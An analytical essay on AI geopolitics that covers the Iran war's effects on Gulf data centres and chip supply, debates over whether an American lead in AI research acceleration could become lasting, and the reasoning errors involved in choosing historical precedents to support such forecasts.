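*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman 2026), written for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the best case for the Gulf as a centre of computing. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 GW of AI capacity, and Soliman gives three reasons why they can succeed. Their state investment funds can spend $30–50 billion on a single gigawatt and wait decades for a return. Their energy is cheap and abundant. They are also close to large markets. Mumbai is about 2,000 kilometres from the Gulf and about 13,000 from Virginia, and a signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast.

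Each reason has a weakness. The UAE can invest in data centres anywhere, and it is already investing in American sites and in a joint venture in France. Epoch AI cites a researcher's finding that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Distance is a minor obstacle, as it was for western China's data centres, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say signal delay is not yet a significant factor in most uses of AI. If it becomes one, a data centre in Mumbai would be closer still.

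The Gulf's plans would have been a large share of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a forecast of more than 100 GW by 2030. The Gulf would have less than a tenth of that even if it finished everything by then. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted much more than 10 percent, even without the war.

The UAE also depends on the United States for its chips. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

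### What the war did to the data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, its armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of a planned 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi.

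Forecasters disagreed about what would follow. In April the World Economic Forum (2026) expected a lasting slowdown, with investment moving to places that are safer and easier to insure. Soliman argued in May that nothing fundamental had changed. In June *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported that experts thought the big companies would not leave.

By September the outcome lay between these forecasts. The Straits Times reported that work on the first phase would continue with extra protection, and that its first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. It said the rest of the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, chambers inside mountains. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted six months after the attacks. G42,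 the Emirati company in charge, said work was going as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost.

The interception figures explain why one large campus is a bad idea. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 got through, so the defenders stopped about 93 percent. Soliman takes this as a sign that defending data centres is feasible. For any one target, however, the chance that at least one of n missiles gets through is

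1 − 0.93ⁿ

With ten missiles this is about 52 percent. The formula assumes that each interception is independent, and real attacks mix missiles with drones, but it shows how quickly a good defence fails when an enemy concentrates its attack on one place. Spreading the campus over many sites limits what one hit can destroy.

Soliman also points out that Taiwan built its chip industry under decades of Chinese threats. But no missile has hit a chip factory there, so Taiwan is a poor guide to how investors behave after an attack. The price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a short war would leave a UAE data centre worth 1.7 percent less than an American one, and a long war 7.8 percent less. Before the war, it was worth 3.5 percent more.

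Iran's choice of targets had political causes too. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made investment in data centres a test of loyalty and then used the data centres for military purposes. The UAE got its chips through its alliance with the United States, but that alliance also made it a target, and it was easy to strike because it is close to Iran.

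### What the war did to chip supply

The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. Several writers expected this to hurt AI far outside the Gulf. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* warned about chip makers' supplies of helium and bromine, since Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) described tight supplies of factory inputs, and The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026) argued that higher gas prices would endanger American data centres.

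Epoch AI disagreed on grounds of cost. TSMC's electricity bill was about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3 percent of its revenue. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent, but TSMC was profitable enough to pay double for power. Chip makers use about a quarter of the world's helium and could outbid most other buyers for the remaining supply. American gas prices hardly moved, because export terminals were already full and could not ship more gas to Asia.

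The cautious forecast was right. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has kept growing about 2.5 times a year. Its data end in mid-2026, and chips take months to make, so the data would not show a late shortage. Trade figures suggest that no such shortage occurred. Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026) reported in November that AI hardware had made Taiwan a larger supplier to the United States than mainland China.

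Energy shipments recovered more slowly. Tankers returned after a June agreement between the United States and Iran, according to World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026), but fighting resumed in July. In October, *Hormuz reopening no longer hinges on a US-Iran deal* (2026), from the ship-tracking firm Kpler, reported that crude oil shipments were near their pre-war level but shipments of refined products were still 50 percent below it. The strait mattered very little to chip makers compared with oil buyers, because chip makers need only small amounts of what passes through it and can pay almost any price.

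### Months and decades

Location constrains a country when a crisis lasts longer than it takes to find or build a substitute. Chip makers could replace Gulf helium within weeks by outbidding other buyers, but a data centre takes two or three years to replace. Volume production of advanced chips in Arizona took four and a half years to begin, and AI chips made there still had to be finished in Taiwan.

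If a war or blockade stopped Taiwan's chip factories for a few months, replacements could not be built in time at any price. Insurance Journal puts the output of industries that use chips directly at almost $6 trillion a year. AI would be hit especially hard because its computing capacity is growing so fast. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If new chips stopped for a year, the world would end that year with about 30 percent of the AI compute it would otherwise have had.

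It is less clear who would gain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that everyone would lose Taiwan's chips but China's own production would suffer less. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the American one. Both claims can be true, since China's other industries use many imported chips while Huawei makes its AI chips in China.

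At its expected 2026 output, however, Huawei would take about 14 years to close the gap. The shares above imply that the United States has about 10 million more H100-equivalents than China, and Huawei's output would be worth about 750,000 H100s a year. That output would presumably grow and American chips would wear out, which would shorten the time, but a crisis of several months would leave the American lead in installed compute almost intact.

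Governments and companies can change where chips are made over decades. The American chip industry's trade association estimates that the United States made 37 percent of the world's chips in 1990 and 12 percent in 2020. TSMC expects to have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips in Arizona once all its planned factories there are open. Unlike Mackinder's Heartland, the centre of chip making has moved across an ocean within one working lifetime, so anyone arguing about who will lead AI in 2045 cannot assume that it will stay where it is.

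## The claim that the first country to advanced AI keeps its lead

Chip factories take decades to move, but some people expect the contest over AI to end much sooner. They argue that the first country with sufficiently advanced AI could use it to build still better AI, so its rivals would never catch up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and keep doing so.

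Policy documents usually claim less. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that democracies had "a narrow window to pull ahead". Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives the fullest argument in its paper *2028* (2026). It expects AI that transforms society to exist by 2028, and thinks the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by then. To gain that lead, governments would have to tighten chip controls and stop distillation attacks, in which Chinese laboratories use thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it would gain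 from both policies.

### How a lead could feed itself

AI models now do a growing share of AI research, so a laboratory with a better model can do research faster and should reach its next improvement sooner. Anthropic argues that chips add to this effect because researchers with more compute can run more experiments and find better training methods. In this argument, an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in methods and eventually a lasting lead in AI.

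Revenue may have the same effect, because it pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026.

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate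 came from an index combining many benchmark tests. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most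 informative.

Even so, a doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's ability depends on the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two to four means that software must contribute three. Software research also needs chips for experiments, and Cotra assumes that chips and research work matter equally:

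Software progress = √(research work × experiment compute)

With the same chips, tripling software progress takes nine times as much research work. Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve, which is weak confirmation because people often overrate their own tools. But if the speed-up keeps growing as models improve, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at almost everything) within a year.

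METR studied one company, so its evidence that research is speeding up does not show that the leader is pulling away. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google close behind. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 174, five points ahead of OpenAI's best. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above the earlier trend but call it "just one data point".

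### Compute shares as a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used countries' shares of compute to forecast which would lead. In *Why America Wins*, the group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and expects these shares to last through 2027.

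A country's share of compute matters less than the amount a single project can use. The forecast assumes that China pools two-thirds of its chips in one national project that has 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. China would then stay three to six months behind through 2028, despite having only a fifth of America's compute.

The obvious reply is that China has more talent, since it has four times America's population and awards twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project answers that researchers without chips cannot test their ideas. It modelled a laboratory with 1,000 times as many workers, each as good as the best human, and estimated that progress would be only 25 times as fast. Cotra's square-root formula gives a similar figure, about 32.

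They conclude from this that a twofold to fourfold advantage in talent would barely matter, but that doesn't follow for the present. If 1,000 times the talent makes progress 25 times as fast, four times the talent should make it almost twice as fast, which is as much as the American project could gain from its lead in compute. The number of human researchers stops mattering only once AI does most of the research. They also doubt that China has a talent advantage, because America can draw on immigrants from the whole world.

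The forecast has held up well. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, puts the United States' share of the compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power. China's lag is also roughly what the forecast predicted, but there was little sign in 2026 of the pooling that the forecast assumed. That year, Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* described Chinese laboratories as competing with one another to survive.

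Graylin, a technology executive who wrote the paper for the New York-based Asia Society, disputes the broader claim too. For a lead to become a decisive strategic advantage, the contest must have a finish line, rivals must be slow to copy, the leader must turn better models into military or economic power, and rivals must fail to respond effectively.

### Whether there is a finish line

Graylin sees AI development as continuous, with no threshold that decides a winner. Anthropic partly agrees, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a line after which one side has won. A lead could still become permanent without such a line if it kept growing.

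The closest thing to a finish line is the point at which AI can do AI research without people. If progress then became 25 times as fast, as in the AI Futures Project's model, a three-month lag would equal more than six years of progress at the old pace. The follower would still reach the leader's present level three months later, so the leader would have to use those months to stop it.

The date of this takeoff matters as much as whether it happens. Jeffrey Ding, whose theory holds that wide use of a technology matters more than inventing it, notes in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the predicted date keeps moving later. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and the 2026 paper says 2028. METR's later findings make a short timeline more plausible than it was when Ding wrote. But even the AI Futures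 Project accepts that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came in the 2030s, because by then it could be making large numbers of its own chips.

### How quickly rivals copy

America's lead in AI is usually measured by the gap between closed models, the best of which are American, and open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run it.

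*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release, so being open and being Chinese are separate reasons for a lag.

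On these figures, Chinese developers took about 650 days to get from DeepSeek-R1's score to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, and the makers of closed models took about 720 days to make the same gain. Other pairs of models would give a different ratio, but the Chinese lag did not grow.

China's lag behind America shrank by two months between the two models, which is hard to explain if compute decides who leads. By Cotra's formula, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute and the same amount of research work would make software progress at 1/√5, or 45 percent, of the leader's pace. If hardware grew equally fast in both countries and supplied half of all progress, China's overall pace would have been about 72 percent of America's, and its lag would have grown by about six months.

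Anthropic attributes the difference to distillation, smuggled chips and the use of American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Graylin replies that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and that all laboratories distil one another's models. The AI Futures Project favours stricter chip controls but also thinks that secrets leak when competitors read published papers, hire each other's researchers and learn a lot by talking to a model. Better enforcement would lengthen the lag if Anthropic is right, but it would help much less if ideas mostly spread through papers and hiring.

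A lag measured in months also changes its meaning when progress speeds up:

Gap in ability = pace of progress × lag

When progress doubles in speed, a three-month lag represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before. The table shows the position one year after a leader with a three-month lead over a follower doubles its pace.

| What the follower does | Lag after a year | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
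|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace at the same time | 1.5 months | 3 |
| Copies the leader after three months | 3 months | 6 |
| Keeps its old pace | 7.5 months | 15 |

A steady lag can therefore hide a growing gap in ability. If progress is now twice as fast as before, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag equals 128 days at the old speed, almost exactly DeepSeek-R1's 130. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast, as METR found across all developers, the lag equals 90 days, and the gap has narrowed somewhat. Graylin's longer comparison shows a narrowing gap even if progress has doubled in speed. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 12 to 14 months in the past and two or three in 2026. Doubling the recent figure gives four to six months, still at most half of the earlier one.

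The lag also depends on the task. Barry found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). An adversary interested in hacking would therefore have been about twice as far behind as the general index suggests.

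Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. This extrapolation deserves no more trust than the one that reaches superintelligence within a year, but it suggests that a lead would shrink rather than last.

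All these figures compare models that the public can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that laboratories hold stronger models back, and that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when those models are included. The American lead may therefore be longer than three months. But Anthropic also reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, which would make China's real lag shorter than the lag of its open-weight models. Nobody outside the laboratories knows which effect is larger.

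Benchmarks are an unreliable guide. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging models from different years by a single set of tests, because each test reflects what was hard when it was written. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

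### Turning better models into power

Anthropic thinks an army could deploy a new model's abilities "in weeks, not years". The paper's best example of quick use is civilian. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A hostile government with the same model could have found those bugs first and used them for spying or sabotage.

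Graylin doubts that such advantages last long enough to matter. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon matched Mythos on cybersecurity tests. The American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model, and planners of the 2026 operations against Iran reportedly used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A three-month lead in the laboratory would disappear before such an approval was complete.

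Ding's research on earlier technologies supports this objection. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Software firms have to adjust too. ChinAI describes an OpenAI team that built a product entirely from AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work. One reader replied that Ding barely considers whether AI might improve itself, and METR's findings have strengthened that criticism. But METR measured well-specified tasks, so its findings may not apply to work like reorganising an air force.

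Graylin and Ding disagree about which country is better at using AI. Graylin cites ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users in China, and the 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Ding, responding to a similar claim by Anthropic, notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding's measure is better because downloads and chatbot users are weak evidence of productive use, though cloud computing may not predict how firms will use AI.

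A lead in models may not produce an economic lead either. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. If customers can buy nearly the same work for much less, profits will fall, and leading companies will have less money for the compute that is supposed to keep them ahead.

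The United States has had a military lead of this kind before, but Graylin notes that its nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, from 1945 to 1949. In July 1949 American intelligence gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies in the American programme, tested one the next month. During the monopoly, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States had influence, but it had few bombs for most of those years and did not want another war.

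The comparison with nuclear weapons is useful but imperfect. A lead in AI could grow in a way that the nuclear lead did not, because a model can help build its successor, whereas owning a bomb does not make the next one much easier to design. But an AI lead could also be easier to lose, because a thief can steal a finished model by copying a file, while the Soviet Union had to build reactors and plants to make the material for its bomb. Running a stolen model on a large scale would still take many chips.

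### How a rival might respond

A government that expected a rival to dominate it forever would have strong reason to act before that happened. China could pool its chips in one project, steal methods or finished models, or spend more on its own chip factories. It could also attack data centres, as Iran did in the Gulf. The leader could use its AI to strike first, but Graylin argues that even a successful strike on China's infrastructure would bring devastating retaliation. Both sides could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a decisive strategic advantage would require AI that could disarm a nuclear power, which is much harder to achieve than having the best models.

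Whether chip controls provoke an effective response depends on the time frame. Graylin thinks they have sped up China's effort to replace American technology. Anthropic sees little sign that the effort is succeeding, and cites an estimate that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027, when it will produce only 2 percent as much computing power. Anthropic has the stronger argument for the next two years, but the answer is less clear for the 2030s. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak, and by the late 2030s if controls also cover equipment and components.

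The rival might also agree to limits. Anthropic argues that a large American lead would improve the prospects for talks on AI safety and let companies take more care. ChinAI questions whether a large lead makes AI safer, and Ding warns that stricter chip controls would undermine the cooperation those talks need. The AI Futures Project would most like both countries to stop racing and agree on rules.

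### What to watch until the end of 2028

If American progress runs at twice its old pace while China's does not speed up, a Chinese lag of three months at the end of 2026 grows to about 7.5 months after one year and 13.5 after two. The two-year figure is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. A lead that large by then therefore requires Chinese laboratories to gain almost nothing from AI-assisted research, or American progress to accelerate further.

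| Observation | If the lead is growing | If the lead is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of new Chinese models behind American ones | Over 6 months by the end of 2027 and over 12 by the end of 2028 | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
| Pace of progress in Chinese laboratories | Well below the American pace | Close to it, perhaps after a short delay |
| Scores of the leading American companies | One company pulls away from the others | First place keeps changing hands |
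| China's share of compute | The lag grows as the share falls | The lag stays much the same as the share falls |

How far the follower is behind depends on both the lag and the pace of progress. If progress doubles in speed again and the lag stays at three months, the follower will be missing what used to be a year of progress. The gap in ability would then have grown, and a new weapon or scientific method might appear within it. The best sign of whether the gap matters would be whether the leader gets concessions in those three months that it could not have got before, and whether it keeps them once the rival has a similar model.

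Public scores are not enough to complete the table. Outside evaluators would also need to know when unreleased models at each laboratory, including the Chinese laboratories, reached a given level. Anthropic showed METR this kind of information and then redacted it.

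## How precedents are chosen to fit a conclusion

People outside the AI laboratories cannot yet measure whether the leader is pulling away, so many of them argue from history. A writer who already has a conclusion can usually find a precedent for it. The arguments about coal, the Heartland, leading sectors, indexes of resources, electricity, the location of computing and being first to advanced AI all have some version of this problem. Most of their advocates began with a winner, looked for what it had, and said less about states that had the same thing and lost. Some changed a definition or a measure, as Mackinder did with the boundaries of the Heartland. Many also assumed that the outcome was inevitable.

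Post hoc choice means picking the cases, the factor or the measure after learning the outcome, or with a preferred conclusion already in mind. Honest writers can do this too, because most events resemble many earlier ones.

### One event, many classes

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn used the example of a man called John Smith to show that an estimate of someone's chance of surviving another year depends on which group he is compared with. Smith is 30, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's invented figures, 98 of every 100 men aged 30 survive the year, as do 90 of every 100 residents of India and 20 of every 100 men with cancer.

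A reference class is the set of past cases from which an argument draws its precedent or its odds. Venn thought that choosing one was fairly easy when the classes fit inside one another. If Smith is a 30-year-old man, men of 30 are a better guide to him than all men or all animals, because they resemble him more closely. The choice is harder when classes overlap, as people living in India and people with cancer do. If Smith belongs to both, the ideal class would be 30-year-old men in India with cancer, but there may be no statistics on them.

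Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, though philosophers often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency within a class. He answers that all probabilities are conditional. Smith has no single chance of survival, only a chance given his age, another given his illness, and so on. This makes each number's meaning clear, but Hájek concedes that someone who has to act still needs to know which number to use.

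An insurance company can partly escape the reference class problem because it makes thousands of predictions and can check how often they come true, but the question of which country will lead in AI is an individual case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem across many predictions made together but cannot solve it for an individual case.

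### Oil, electricity, railways and the bomb

AI belongs to many overlapping classes, and people in the debate have compared it with at least four earlier technologies. Each comparison has some basis and leads to a different forecast.

| Precedent | How AI resembles it | What happened | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Many countries need an input that few supply | The price quadrupled in 1973–74, but OPEC's share of world output fell from about half to under a third by 1985 | Countries with chip factories or data centres gain power for about a decade, until buyers find substitutes |
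| Electricity | Almost every industry can use it | American factories took about four decades to get the full benefit | The country that uses AI most widely leads, but only after decades |
| Railways | Companies spend huge sums on equipment before they earn much | Britain opened the first locomotive line between two cities in 1830, but the United States had more track by 1840 | Other large countries soon catch up, and many investors lose money |
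| Nuclear weapons | A few laboratories might upset the military balance | The American monopoly lasted four years | The leader has a short monopoly, followed by a standoff |

The choice of precedent also affects the advice. Someone who compares AI to oil will want to secure supplies, and someone who compares it to electricity will want to train engineers. The nuclear comparison can support either a crash programme or arms control, depending on whether one looks at 1945 or the later treaties.

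Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared countries that host data centres to OPEC, Ding relied on electricity as a precedent, Graylin cited the nuclear monopoly, and OpenAI cited railways and power grids. Each precedent fits the policy recommended by the writer who used it. This is not evidence of bad faith, because the writers may have reached their policies by studying the precedents. But a reader who saw only one of these arguments would not know how much its forecast depended on the comparison.

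Every precedent also differs from AI in some relevant way. The atomic bomb had no commercial market, and railways could not improve their own design. One could try to fix this, as Venn did, by narrowing the class to technologies that are useful in every industry, easy to copy, militarily important and able to speed up their own development. But AI would then be the only member, leaving no past cases from which to estimate the odds.

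### The aircraft that did not come back

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only successes and missing the failures that shared the same feature. The best-known example comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's work on the vulnerability of American aircraft during the Second World War, when analysts could examine damage only on aircraft that returned.

Suppose 100 aircraft each take one hit, 25 of them in an engine. Fifteen of those 25 crash, as do 5 of the 75 hit elsewhere. Mechanics at the base then count 10 holes in engines and 70 in other places, because most of the aircraft hit in an engine did not return. Engine hits brought down 60 percent of the aircraft they struck and other hits only about 7 percent, so the engines need armour more than the places where the mechanics find most of the holes.

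Wald could work out what had happened to the missing aircraft because he knew how many had set out. Let aⱼ be the share of all aircraft that returned with j hits, and q the chance that an aircraft survives any one hit. If hits had been harmless, the share returning with j hits would have been larger, at aⱼ/qʲ. All the aircraft would have come back, so these shares must add up to 1:

a₀ + a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + … = 1

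In one of Wald's examples 400 aircraft set out and 380 returned. Of these, 320 had no hits, 32 had one, 20 had two, 4 had three, 2 had four and 2 had five. The equation gives a q of about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15 percent chance of bringing an aircraft down. (This assumes that all hits were equally dangerous and that nothing else caused a crash.)

Writers on the rise of great powers rarely know how many states had the factor they favour. They would need a list of every state that had it, including those that never led, which are easy to find.

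| Favoured factor | State that had it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and steel | The Soviet Union, the largest producer of both from the mid-1970s | It broke up in 1991 |
| Electricity | China, which has generated more than the United States since about 2011 | American companies still built the leading AI models |
| Broadband | South Korea, which had the most subscribers per person around 2002 | The largest internet companies grew up in the United States |
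| Being first with a weapon | Germany, which fired the first long-range ballistic missiles in 1944 | It surrendered in May 1945 |
| Location | Egypt, where the Suez Canal opened in 1869 | Britain occupied the country in 1882 |
| Precious metal | Spain, which received vast amounts of American silver in the sixteenth century | The crown repeatedly defaulted on its debts |

Like Jablonsky's four countries, these examples refute only the claim that a factor is sufficient. A critic can list failures for any factor, including good government, but such a list is as selective as the argument it is meant to rebut. Suppose that 10 out of 100 states have some factor and 2 of them go on to lead, while 3 of the other 90 do. Eight of the 10 states with the factor don't lead, yet states with it are six times as likely to lead as states without it. Evidence about a factor therefore has to include how often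 states lead with it and how often they lead without it.

### Studying only the winners

Ding chose some of his cases by their outcome, which social scientists call selection on the dependent variable (the result being explained). Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how much this can matter by testing well-known arguments on wider sets of cases.

Some scholars argued that weak trade unions help poor countries grow. They had studied fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that all five governments kept tight control over workers. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions and strikes were free, to 4, where the state controlled or banned unions or violence against workers was very severe. She compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian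 countries, control over labour accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample of developing countries, it accounted for 7 percent, and the relation was slightly negative.

Specialists studied East Asia because they knew the region, not because its economies had grown quickly. But those economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region had almost the same effect as choosing fast-growing countries. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a study that allowed for other influences on growth might still find an effect.

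Another test concerned the American sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which she based on France, Russia and China. She argued that revolutions begin when foreign military pressure forces rulers to attempt reforms. A powerful upper class blocks the reforms, the state breaks down, and peasants in self-governing villages rebel. Skocpol used contrasting cases to check some of these steps, but not the claim that foreign pressure starts the process.

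Geddes tested whether foreign threats led to revolution in nine Latin American countries that had the kind of landowners and villages the theory required. A country counted as threatened if it had lost a war and been invaded or lost territory, and Geddes allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Seven such defeats led to no revolution. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. The countries were not a random sample, but the result suggests that foreign pressure is common and revolution rare.

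A study's end date can also bias it. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile, which peaked at 84 percent in 1955, then fell to 5 percent in 1960 and was 10 percent in 1961. He ended his study there and suggested that rival groups would eventually learn that driving up prices was futile. Prices were soon rising quickly again, and hyperinflation followed in the 1970s. Similarly, how far Chinese open-weight models appear to lag depends on whether one measures on the day of a new release or a month later.

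*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias, notes that disputes over it often get stuck on misunderstandings about the dependent variable. Studying only winners is also a fair way to test whether a factor is necessary, because a single winner without it would refute the claim. But this method cannot distinguish an important necessary factor from one that winners and losers alike had, such as water in a tomato competition.

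### How often a match arises by chance

Choosing the factor after seeing the winners makes a match very likely, even if none of the factors has any effect. Suppose a historian considers 20 possible causes of leadership, such as coal, a navy, a central bank or a Protestant majority. Suppose also that each is present in any given state with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The chance that three past leaders all have a particular factor is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8. The chance that at least one of the 20 factors is shared by all three is

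1 − (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 0.93

On average, the historian will find two or three such factors. Even if the historian checked only the nine elements on Morgenthau's list, the chance of finding at least one match would be 70 percent.

A stricter historian also requires the factor to be absent from three comparable states that did not lead. A particular factor now passes with a probability of 1 in 64, and the chance that at least one passes is

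1 − (63/64)²⁰ ≈ 0.27

This is a large improvement, but accidental matches are still common, and they become more common if the historian can also choose how to measure each factor. A navy could be measured by the number of ships, their total tonnage or spending as a share of income. Three measures for each factor would give 60 candidates, and if these were all independent, the chance of a match would rise to 61 percent.

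The non-leaders are just as useful when one of the 20 factors does decide who leads. That factor will pass both tests, but with leaders alone, an average of 2.4 irrelevant factors will pass too, so the historian would probably credit the wrong one. Adding three non-leaders lowers that average to 0.3.

Real factors and states are not independent. Britain and the United States had similar laws, a common language and plenty of coal, so they would share many features even if none of these mattered. That makes accidental matches among leaders more likely than the calculation suggests. Factors also come in groups, since a state with a large navy usually has a good tax system, and this reduces the number of separate chances to find a match. The assumption of one half matters less than it seems, because any other probability would make a match in the six-state test less likely. The calculation does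 not establish whether a given theory is true, but it shows that fitting three winners is weak evidence for it.

### Was England likely to be first?

In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a 1975 working paper that became an article in 1977, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued that the fact that England industrialised first does not show that it had been the most likely country to do so. People who ask why England was first usually assume that it had some advantage, and Crafts challenged that assumption.

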